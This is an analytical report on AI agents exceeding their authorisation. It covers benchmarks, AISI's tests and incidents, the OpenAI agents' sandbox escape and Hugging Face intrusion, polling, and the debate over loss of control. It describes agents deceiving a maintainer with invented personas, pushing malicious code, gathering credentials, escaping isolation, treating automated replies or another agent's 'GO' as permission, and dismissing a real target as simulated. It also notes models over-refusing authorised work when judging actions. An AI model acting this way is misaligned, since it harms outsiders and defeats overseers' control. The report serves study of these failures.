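*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask, adds that models ask less often while acting than their own judgements would suggest. It also cites SteerBench-Work, a study in which models judging somebody else's action held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through. Together, these findings suggest that models are too cautious when they only judge an action and not cautious enough when they are doing the work themselves. If so, a developer cannot find out how an agent will behave by asking it what it would do.

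*DelegationBench* also points out that AuthorizationBench measures only one kind of error, overreach. An agent that asked about every step would score well but annoy its users, so developers who train an agent to lower its out-of-scope rate also need to count its unnecessary questions.

### Small steps that add up

AuthorizationBench stops each run after 35 turns or at the time limit, whichever comes first, and checks for actions named in advance. This works for a clear breach such as the forum post, but an agent can also exceed its authority gradually. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization drift" for cases where each step looks reasonable but the cumulative result goes too far.

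The paper divides drift into four types. In data drift, the agent moves from the records it is allowed to use to related ones. In tool drift, it uses tools or powers it was not given. In scope drift, its actions affect people or systems outside the task. In time drift, the effects outlast the job, for example when the agent schedules follow-up work that nobody requested.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise one customer's complaint. The agent opens the customer's order, which it needs, and then the payment history, which might be relevant. It notices similar complaints and reads those customers' records too. It saves everything to its memory in case the manager asks again. A judge who looks at any one of these steps on its own might approve it, although the manager never authorised a lasting file on several customers.

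The categories are broader than those in the other studies. They include failing to keep necessary logs and processing data without the required consent. An agent could do either while following its user's instructions exactly, so some of what counts as drift is better described as a breach of data protection rules.

### AISI's 122 runs with internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got its first figures on the problem by accident. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking skill. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and, as OpenAI did in its own hacking evaluation, switched off the filters against dangerous hacking.

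On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems and stopped all the runs within an hour. A review of 122 runs with seven models then found 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also sent malicious files to real people, and one left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

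AISI gives the number of runs for each model, so rates can be calculated. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs, or about 3 percent. The other nine runs with such actions were among Mythos 5's 43, or about 21 percent. The difference is large, but Mythos 5's runs were not independent trials. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents built on what it had left.

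The set-up also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve without exceeding the intended task. This resembles the unsolvable tasks in the Hugging Face evaluation. AISI does not think the faulty prompt fully explains the behavior, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI had assumed that models with safety training did not need to be told to leave outsiders alone, so it had not given the agents that instruction. Willison says the institute itself "accidentally attacked other companies", which places responsibility on the people who ran the test. AISI accepts part of that criticism. The agents' actions were still unauthorised, because the maintainer had no connection with the test and a challenge on a simulated network could not reasonably be read as permission to deceive him.

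### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

Two months later, AISI published a test of whether a newer model would do something similar. The test used a simulation so that no attack could reach a real person. Another language model, the auditor, simulated the outside world by producing the websites and replies that the agent saw. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes how the auditor could go back and correct a mistake that might reveal the simulation. Most scenarios opened with a model's summary of earlier work, because such summaries had contributed to the July incident.

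AISI measured how often models completed a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The filters against dangerous hacking were off, and AISI thinks they would probably have blocked much of this behaviour.

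AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Claude Code, by contrast, never overstepped in the paired test when its prompt stated the limits. Stating the limits clearly seems to work better for a short chore than for a long hacking task with a difficult goal.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, yet it also attacked the most. This is the reverse of the pattern in AuthorizationBench, probably because the agents received different replies. In AuthorizationBench the simulated user refused forbidden proposals, but in AISI's test an automated message told the agent to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated that message as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A business that sets up automatic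 replies to keep its agents working could lose any protection it gets from agents asking permission.

OpenAI reaches a different conclusion from its own tests, in which Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. One test simulated 54,218 tasks for Astra and produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket. In one flagged case, Astra used a login credential to read workplace messages. Astra did, however, search for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

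Both results could be correct. Astra may overstep less than its predecessor across a wide range of work and still be more likely to attack outsiders when it faces a hard hacking task without filters. A single ranking of the two models would hide this difference. OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

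These figures describe older models; by December, AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that this model and GPT-6 Astra took over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. AISI had told them to attack it, so the result measures their ability to attack, not whether they stay in scope.

### Ten tasks at 19.2 percent

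A rate per task grows quickly over several tasks. If an agent oversteps on 19.2 percent of its tasks, it stays in scope on 80.8 percent of them. If the tasks are also independent, the chance that it stays in scope on all ten is 0.808 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 12 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.192)^10 = 1 − 0.808^10 ≈ 0.88

If a user delegated ten such tasks, the agent would therefore have about an 88 percent chance of overstepping at least once. That chance would be about 67 percent with the best configuration in AuthorizationBench and about 95 percent with the worst.

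The calculation is correct, but it does not describe ordinary use, partly because real tasks are not independent. Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of their tasks three times with each of the 24 configurations. If the repeats had been independent, with a 19.2 percent risk each time, an agent would have overstepped at least once in about 47 percent of the sets of three. The actual figure was 24.3 percent, because agents tended to overstep on the same tasks every time and stay in scope on the others.

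One person's tasks also tend to resemble one another. Suppose, as an extreme case, that agents always overstep on the work of 19.2 percent of users and never on anyone else's. The average risk per task is still 19.2 percent, but a randomly chosen user who delegates ten tasks has a 19.2 percent chance of at least one overstep, rather than the 88 percent expected if the tasks were independent. Real users probably fall between these extremes. Many would also change their instructions after the first bad experience, which would lower the risk for later tasks.

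Applying the 19.2 percent rate to everyday tasks is even less reliable than assuming independence, because everyday tasks differ from those in the benchmark. If the true risk were one in a thousand per task, the chance of at least one overstep in ten independent tasks would be about 1 percent. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra had roughly one serious flag per 1,600 tasks. That figure should not replace the 19.2 percent, because it excludes minor oversteps and does not come from real customers, but it shows how much the rate can change depending on which tasks researchers choose and what they count.

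### Tasks built to tempt

The best-known early experiments of this kind concerned blackmail. In 2025, Anthropic gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. The models learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, and many threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail was an obvious way to avoid being replaced. The results therefore showed that models could resort to blackmail under strong pressure, but not that AI office assistants were likely to do so.

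The newer tests use more ordinary temptations, but they still select for scenarios that contain them. Every AuthorizationBench task is derived from a case in which an agent actually overstepped, and each includes some pressure to do so again. Qu and colleagues ran two scripted agents, one cautious and one overeager, on each scenario and kept it only if the overeager one fell into more traps. This filter helps the test distinguish careful agents from careless ones, but it also removes every task in which nothing could go wrong, and such tasks may be most of what people delegate.

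*SNARE*, which built its scenarios specifically to bring out overeager behaviour, reports a rate of 19.51 percent over 10,000 runs. The closeness to AuthorizationBench's 19.2 percent is probably a coincidence, rather than a sign that agents overstep about a fifth of the time in general. The two studies used different tasks and definitions, and either could have produced a higher or lower figure by making its traps more or less tempting.

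The true rate could also be higher than 19.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues count only the actions they listed in advance, so an agent that overstepped in some other way passed. Their runs are also too short to show problems that appear after hours or days, such as a lost instruction or the gradual build-up that *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* describes. Choosing tempting tasks raises the measured rate and these omissions lower it, but nobody has measured by how much. The rates are most useful for comparing agents, or conditions, on the same set of tasks.

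### Models that suspect a test

Agents can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on the institute's research platform had, despite precautions, identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was. According to Help Net Security, AISI regards awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra results.

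This awareness could bias a result in either direction. An agent might behave better because it expects someone to read the record, or worse because it believes no real person will suffer. In the second case, AISI's 29.2 percent would overstate what Astra would do to real people. AISI nevertheless concludes from the transcripts and earlier incidents that it is "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation.

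The July incident shows why an agent's belief that everything is simulated is not very reassuring. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines the reasons Mythos 5 gave for treating its real target as part of the exercise. The model argued that the environment had to be artificial because its clock showed 2026, which was the correct year but which the model took for a future date. It also argued that the maintainer had to be an invented character because responsible designers would never expect it to attack a stranger. This second argument is circular because it assumes that the designers intended the attack.

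*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a way to make tests harder for agents to recognise. The researchers start with the record of a real session between a person and a programming agent. A language model finds a natural point to cut it, just before the person's next message. An auditor model then takes over and steers the session towards a situation in which the agent might overstep. The agent sees a history with the detail and untidiness of real work. A judge reads the whole record but counts only misbehaviour after the cut.

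This should produce more natural behaviour than an invented company and emails, at least at the start. But the method addresses only one of the two problems. The auditor still aims for a particular kind of overstep, so the resulting rate would describe realistic sessions that the auditor had steered towards it. The longer a session continues after the cut, the more of it the auditor has invented, and an agent may begin to notice.

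### Disputed judgements of scope

AuthorizationBench uses Claude Opus 5.5 to decide whether an action was out of scope. As a check, a person judged 100 of the runs without seeing the model's judgments and agreed with it on 97.

In one of the three disagreements, the user had asked the agent to send the dates of some shows to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The person thought this exceeded a request for dates. The model treated the additions as useful context, and they did not match the forbidden action on its list, which was to send the user's complete records, including guest lists and unreleased recordings. Both positions are reasonable, since many performers would want the venue included but some might have a reason to keep it private.

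The 97 percent agreement is high partly because the question was narrow. The model had to decide whether a listed action had occurred, which is easier than deciding from scratch what a user would have allowed. Qu and colleagues also checked their verdicts by having 50 runs labelled again. Agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good for a question of this kind, but some verdicts depended on who or what was judging.

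Such disputes probably distort the overall rate less than the choice of tasks does. If the model had erred in the same direction in all three disagreements, and at the same frequency throughout the study, the rate would be about 16 or 22 percent instead of 19.2. The disputes matter more when two agents have similar rates, since a gap of two or three points could come from how the judge interpreted a few ambiguous requests.

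## What the public, users and professionals say

In early 2026, few Americans thought of agents when they thought of AI. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults from February 17 to 23 and included a question about the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots came first with 29 percent, followed by robots and science fiction with 8 percent. AI agents got less than half a percent. Many respondents therefore probably have to guess what "agent" means when a pollster uses the word, and some may picture a robot.

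### Control, harm and everyday errands

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, includes one of the few questions that name agents. Asked which concerned them more, 52 percent of adults chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. People had to pick one, so many of the 52 percent may fear agents too. Both options concern harm to humanity, so the question doesn't measure concern about smaller harms, such as an agent deleting someone's inbox.

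In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. People could rate every goal as important, so the poll doesn't show which they would put first. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made voters choose which worried them more, economic disruption or AI falling out of human control, and they leaned towards economic disruption.

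Questions about particular tasks give a better idea of how people might use an agent. Between June 26 and 29, the polling company YouGov asked 1,126 adult citizens what they would let AI do without human review or oversight. The most widely accepted tasks were answering their calls and messages and negotiating the price of a major purchase, each of which 28 percent would definitely or probably allow.

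### Whether opinion changed after July

None of these polls has answers to the same question about agents from both before and after July, so they can't show whether the Hugging Face intrusion changed what people think of agents.

Answers to broader questions about AI have changed little. In September, 53 percent of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. According to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), the figure in March was 55 percent, already 11 points higher than a year earlier. Most of the rise came before the summer's incidents.

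A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20 found that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that this was the highest share since polling on the question began in March. But a three-point rise is within the margin of error if the August sample was about the same size, and OpenAI had already admitted its role by the time of the August poll. By September, most respondents had also followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, which alone could have raised the figure.

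Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the best baseline for measuring changes in opinion after OpenAI's admission, because the same 1,241 people answered in both February–March and June–July. The second round ended on July 19, two days before the admission. Between rounds, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42 to 39 percent, which may be due to chance. The survey could detect real shifts, since opposition to a new data centre nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent. Pew Research Center (2026), as reported in TechSpot's *Pew survey* (2026), provides another baseline from late June, when 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Asking either group again would be a much better test than comparing results from different pollsters.

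Pew found in February that 63 percent of people thought AI was advancing too quickly. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in May, and AP-NORC found 64 percent in October. Concern was therefore about level from February to October, but fell from May to October. The Pew and AP-NORC results are hard to compare, though, because Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 percent did, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds.

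### How the question changes the answer

Surveys about shopping show the effect of wording most clearly. On April 7, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how much money they would let an AI shopping agent spend "without your final approval". Most (56 percent) would not let it shop at all, and 24 percent wanted to approve every purchase. Companies with a stake in online shopping have published far higher figures for acceptance of these agents. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports one from Croud, a marketing agency, and another appears in *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* (2026) by PYMNTS, a trade publisher with sponsors. The table shows these figures alongside two other YouGov surveys.

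| Survey | What people were considering | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2025 | Letting AI act on their behalf in retail | 14% |
| YouGov, April 2026 | An AI agent spending any amount without final approval | At most 20% |
| YouGov, separate survey of 1,000 | Letting AI make purchases on their behalf | 42% |
| Croud, August 2026 | Letting AI buy something without approval of that transaction | 69% |
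| PYMNTS, January 2026 | AI agents for shopping | 70% |

Croud found that 69 percent of Americans would let AI buy things without their approval, while YouGov found in April that 20 percent would. Croud's wording probably counts anyone who would allow a single routine purchase, such as more detergent. YouGov asked people to think about a sum of money and let them refuse outright. Its figure seems the safer guide to how people would treat an agent with their payment card, though it is only a guess about a product most of them had never used.

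Answer options also affect poll results on other subjects. Gallup (2026) found that 39 percent thought AI did more harm than good, well below Quinnipiac's figures, but another 52 percent said it did equal amounts of each. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival. In an earlier YouGov survey, 41 percent were concerned that a technology "will cause" the end of the human race. YouGov's statement is much stronger, so the gap is not evidence that fear has grown.

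People also tend to agree with whatever statement a poll presents. In a 2025 poll described by Android Central, 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, and 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24 percent must have agreed with both statements, which are hard to reconcile.

Survey answers may well depend on whether the question says "assistant", "agent" or "rogue AI", since "assistant" suggests something that takes orders and "rogue" implies a loss of control. None of these surveys isolates that effect, but a pollster could do so cheaply by asking random halves of a sample the same question with one word changed.

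### What professionals think

The evidence on professionals is much more limited. YouGov found that 43 percent of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned about technology ending the human race, about the same as everyone else. That group could include sales staff as well as engineers, and the question wasn't about AI agents.

Nearly half of the 73 experienced users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues were software engineers. Participants who had never experienced a given failure thought it would be harder to notice than did those who had experienced it. Experience may teach users what to look for, or users may remember only the noticeable failures. The researchers also compared users' experience of each failure with the attention it gets from researchers. Agents that keep running without progress were among the most common failures and had the least research behind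 them. Leaks of sensitive information, which the fewest participants had experienced, already had an established research community. That priority seems defensible, because a rare leak can do far more damage than a stalled job.

None of this shows what AI researchers or security staff think as a group. Open letters from AI company employees can't show it either, because only people who agree with a letter sign it.

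### People who worry and use AI anyway

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a survey of 5,154 adults conducted between July 5 and August 1. Respondents came from an online panel with quotas, which is weaker than a random sample. Seventy-two percent had used a major AI tool, up from 50 percent in late 2024. Half of all respondents were worried about AI, as were 48 percent of daily users, so rising use is poor evidence that people have stopped worrying.

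People can use AI for tasks such as drafting emails without wanting to hand decisions over to it. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole.

People who use AI more are more willing to delegate to it. In YouGov's June survey, 52 percent of people who used AI at least daily would let it negotiate a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8 percent of people who never used it. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 80 percent of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20 percent of those who never used it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but it could just as easily be that people who already trusted AI were the ones who took it up.

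In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, heavy AI users were much less likely than non-users to expect AI to be bad for the country (29 against 54 percent), but about as likely to expect it to harm personal privacy and data security (69 against 68 percent). Agents need access to the kind of personal data these respondents are worried about.

### An experiment on approving an agent's actions

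*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested what people allow when an agent asks, rather than what they say in surveys they would allow. On August 4 and 5, 113 US residents who did not work in software each supervised an agent through the same scripted day, in which it handled an inbox and calendar, a trip to the airport and the wrap-up afterwards. The agent proposed 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them. The other 7, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond those goals.

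One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model had decided beforehand which actions could run and which needed the person's approval. The third group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Model screened actions | Set own rules |
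|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Out-of-scope requests approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap with the model-screened group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

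The rules had little effect because people mostly chose not to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were asked to approve 199 of the group's 245 out-of-scope actions, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. It is less clear why this group approved so many requests. Part of the reason is that "never" rules had already blocked some of the actions people would have refused. But even with those counted as refusals, 60 percent of the out-of-scope actions went ahead, compared with 40 percent in the first group. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they no longer needed to be as careful. The study can't confirm that, and participants reported a high sense of control in all three groups.

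A user's approval formally authorises an action, but it doesn't show that the user noticed the action had nothing to do with the task. One can fairly object that approval brings an action within scope in the case of the call to the airport to confirm a flight, which about 90 percent of those asked approved and many would welcome. Excluding that call, people still approved 32 percent of the other requests in the first group and 61 percent in the third, where 17 of the 23 people asked let the agent read private messages that the task didn't require.

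The study was small and its setting artificial. No real money or messages were at stake, which may have made participants careless. But they had only 18 actions to consider, described in plain language, and someone facing hundreds of requests a week might read them less closely. Yan ran the study alone, without a formal ethics review, and assigned the last recruits only to the group that set rules, so the assignment was not fully random.

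Even so, the results are reason for caution about any safeguard that depends on a person saying no. In AuthorizationBench, the simulated user refused every forbidden proposal, so asking for approval looked more protective there than it would with these participants. In the model-screened group, the model flagged all seven out-of-scope actions, but people approved nearly half of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, along with three actions the user needed.

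Firm rules avoid hasty approvals, and "never" rules blocked 31 out-of-scope actions without needing a person's decision. But they depend on software recognising what each tool does. In a separate test of Yan's classifier, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have covered.

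## The argument over what the incidents show

OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot" in its August post, meaning it was evidence that, "without proper safeguards", highly capable agents can get around technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further. "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," he said at a conference in November, according to Hindustan Times.

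Whether he is right depends partly on how "loss of control" is defined. In September, a United Nations scientific panel described it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents in July, but it began stopping their runs on July 19, the day an alert drew attention to them. It seems to have lost control mainly because it did not know what the agents were doing.

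Russell also said that the agents "took control of a large part of OpenAI". OpenAI has acknowledged only that they had administrator access to its package store and a research cluster. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still called the takeover "probably the most alarming event in this whole episode", partly because no outsider has publicly assessed how it happened.

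The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* uses a scale for loss of control, from level 0 for normal operation to level 5 for a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms. A scale suits the evidence better than a yes-or-no answer because people who agree about every event in July can still disagree about Russell's claim if they set the threshold in different places.

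The wider case for alarm combines four claims:

1. Agents broke limits that they had registered.
2. Their operators' mistakes do not fully explain this.
3. The danger grows as agents become more capable.
4. Agents should therefore have less autonomy until people can control them better.

### Whether the agents had registered their limits

The best evidence that the agents realised they were exceeding their limits comes from their written reasoning. One agent at Hugging Face described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution." Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. The agents joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

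Some critics object that a language model cannot know or intend anything. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton quotes one who told him, "The only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action." But the claim requires only that an agent correctly stated a limit and then exceeded it, and the records show both. Some agents made similar statements but acted differently. Some that called the attack unethical left the message board, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

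The possibility that agents thought the limit had changed is harder to rule out. One researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that training in teamwork could explain why the agents followed one another's requests. An agent that wrote "unauthorized" and then received a "GO" from another agent may have thought it now had permission. That would be a failure to recognise who can give permission, and it would still be a concern, because an agent that takes permission from any other agent will not keep to a limit for long. This explanation also doesn't fit the agent quoted above, which gave its goal as the reason for continuing.

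In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had accessed Australian and US government databases after they had trouble with research tasks. The journalist Eoin Higgins doubts that the agents had a limit to break. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) writes that "it doesn't appear these agents were restricted from hacking into outside servers". His main evidence is a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a review of the agents' "use of internet access". The post does not describe the agents' instructions, so it can't show whether they prohibited hacking.

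His objection fails in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had tried to block internet access and had told the agents to use only one specified weakness. He may be right that nobody wrote down a ban for the agents that reached government sites. Even then, a request to look something up plainly implies that the agent should not break into a database to find it, just as it would for a human researcher. Publishing the prompts would show what OpenAI told those agents.

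The claim is weakest for the three Anthropic models that apparently mistook real companies for simulated ones, because they had recognized a limit but did not realize they were crossing it.

### Whether operator mistakes explain the incidents

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks talk of autonomous machines distracts from a simpler explanation. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says OpenAI neglected "very basic engineering practices" that could have "perfectly prevented this incident".

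Several security specialists agree with her but emphasise different faults. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer at LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to a caching proxy, which they used to get out of the sandbox, was "entirely unnecessary". Zack Korman told ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, believes OpenAI judged the risk only once, at the start, according to *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026). He thinks a long task needs a new risk assessment whenever the agent gains a capability, including a decision on whether the run should continue.

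These critics are probably right that better engineering would have prevented the intrusion. Weak engineering explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company. AISI's simulated attacks are useful here because the institute gave different models the same test. GPT-6 Astra sometimes completed an attack and GPT-5.5 never did. The operators' choices were the same for both, so the difference must come from the models.

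Dan Shipper, chief executive of the newsletter company Every, thinks the models' behaviour needs no dramatic explanation either. In Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026), he describes a model "trained to be more persistent than usual, with no cyber safeguards" that OpenAI then asked to carry out an exploit. He attributes the behaviour to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the agents ran on a separate internal model, but his general point still holds. That point supports the case for alarm as much as it weakens it, because developers are making agents more persistent so they can finish longer jobs.

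Critics can also reply that developers are responsible for the models' habits, since OpenAI's training rewarded some agents for getting around restrictions. This is true, but it makes "operator mistake" a much broader category. A company can disconnect a package store in an afternoon, while changing what a model does when it gets stuck is a research problem. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that "the world currently doesn't know how to build these systems safely". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

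Daniel Card, a consultant at the security company Xservus, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same weakness. He told ITPro that training and instructions give a model "rules and guidelines", "not hard stops", and may never be suitable for risky systems. Korman compares relying on them to guarding against insider threats by hiring only nice people. Both would focus on permissions, monitoring and network barriers. This is good advice for a business that buys an agent and can't retrain it, but a developer can improve the training as well as these controls.

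The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that complex, tightly connected systems eventually produce. The term fits the way hundreds of agents built on one another's discoveries, but it fits the June 27 alert less well, because that time responders traced the activity to its source and let the run continue.

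### Whether the danger grows with capability

A more capable agent can do more damage when it oversteps, because it can find and break in through unknown server flaws that a less capable agent would miss. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, calling the intrusion "the highest level of autonomy that we've seen" in hacking by a language model. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar capabilities soon.

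It is much less clear that more capable agents overstep more often. AuthorizationBench found no link between completing tasks and staying in scope, and AISI and OpenAI reached opposite conclusions about whether Astra is worse than its predecessor. But the total danger depends on how often agents overstep and how much damage they do each time. If a new model overstepped half as often as the old one but did three times as much damage each time, the expected damage would rise by half.

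Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, set out their position on AI before the 2026 incidents. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises it as the view that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that it will change society gradually. On this view, a model's abilities matter less than how organisations deploy it and what safeguards they put around it.

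The July intrusion supports part of this, because ordinary measures such as isolation and monitoring could have prevented it. But the agents used credentials that nobody had given them. Hugging Face had also never chosen to deploy these agents, so an organisation that adopts agents slowly and carefully can still be harmed by another organisation's carelessness.

Scepticism about AI can also lead to alarm. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about language models, wrote in September that the incidents seemed "possibly illegal" and criticised the US government for doing nothing. The two views are compatible because an unreliable system with wide access can do harm without being especially intelligent.

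*AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) takes its figure from an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating that many incidents. As Higgins points out, Axios also reported that some of them came from tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave. The total is therefore closer to a count of records under review than a count of attacks. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm, but Marcus fairly asks about the others.

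The most alarming forecasts concern harm far greater than the incidents caused. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has considered loss of control the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Its *'Warning shots' for AI* grants that the incidents did no significant damage but argues that a global catastrophe could follow within one to ten years. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he personally puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at over 10 percent. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

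These forecasts depend on arguments about future systems, and the incidents only partly support those arguments. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. That is a small version of something the forecasters fear. But the agents were still trying to pass a test, and Hugging Face locked them out within days. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on AI policy, adds that little about the hack was new. If so, the events of July should change the views of people who had ignored the earlier evidence more than the views of people who had followed it.

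### The case against fully autonomous agents

Well before these incidents, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risk to people grows as users give an agent more control. They define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave some control with a person, but they think the balance of risk and benefit still depends on the task and the kind of human involvement.

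Later evidence fits their concern. In Wang and colleagues' collection, nearly all the incidents that people saw but had no real chance to stop involved agents with high autonomy.

The definition is hard to apply because developers can be wrong about how well their agents are constrained. OpenAI's July agents wrote and ran code beyond their constraints, though OpenAI believed they were isolated. A developer could sincerely promise never to build a fully autonomous agent and still end up with one. Such a rule would therefore need to test how well the constraints hold, as well as whether the developer has set any.

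The usual reply is that an agent loses much of its value if someone has to supervise it. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* calls the appeal of delegating "obvious" and notes that OpenAI's newer agents do more complicated jobs with less direct supervision. A person who must approve each step of a two-hour task has to stay nearby the whole time. Supervision may also be less effective than expected, since Yan's participants often approved requests that went beyond the task.

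Restricting autonomy can also reduce safety. Hugging Face relied on AI agents to analyse the intrusion. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI argued in its July disclosure that models skilled at hacking could help security teams find and fix weaknesses at machine speed. If defenders have to approve every step, they may be too slow to stop attackers who work without that restriction.

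A compromise is to supervise only the steps that matter most. Paul Cragg of NormCyber told ITPro that companies should require a person's approval for anything irreversible, such as deletions, payments, changes to access and external communications. This keeps most of the convenience, but the list should also include reading private messages, which nobody can undo even though it does not look irreversible.

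Even people who agreed on the risk per task could disagree about how much saved time would justify it. More evidence won't settle that disagreement, because it is about values. But nobody currently knows the risk per task. Those who want less autonomy "until control improves" also need to say what test an agent would have to pass, because otherwise the temporary limit has no defined end.

### "Rogue", "escape" and "deception"

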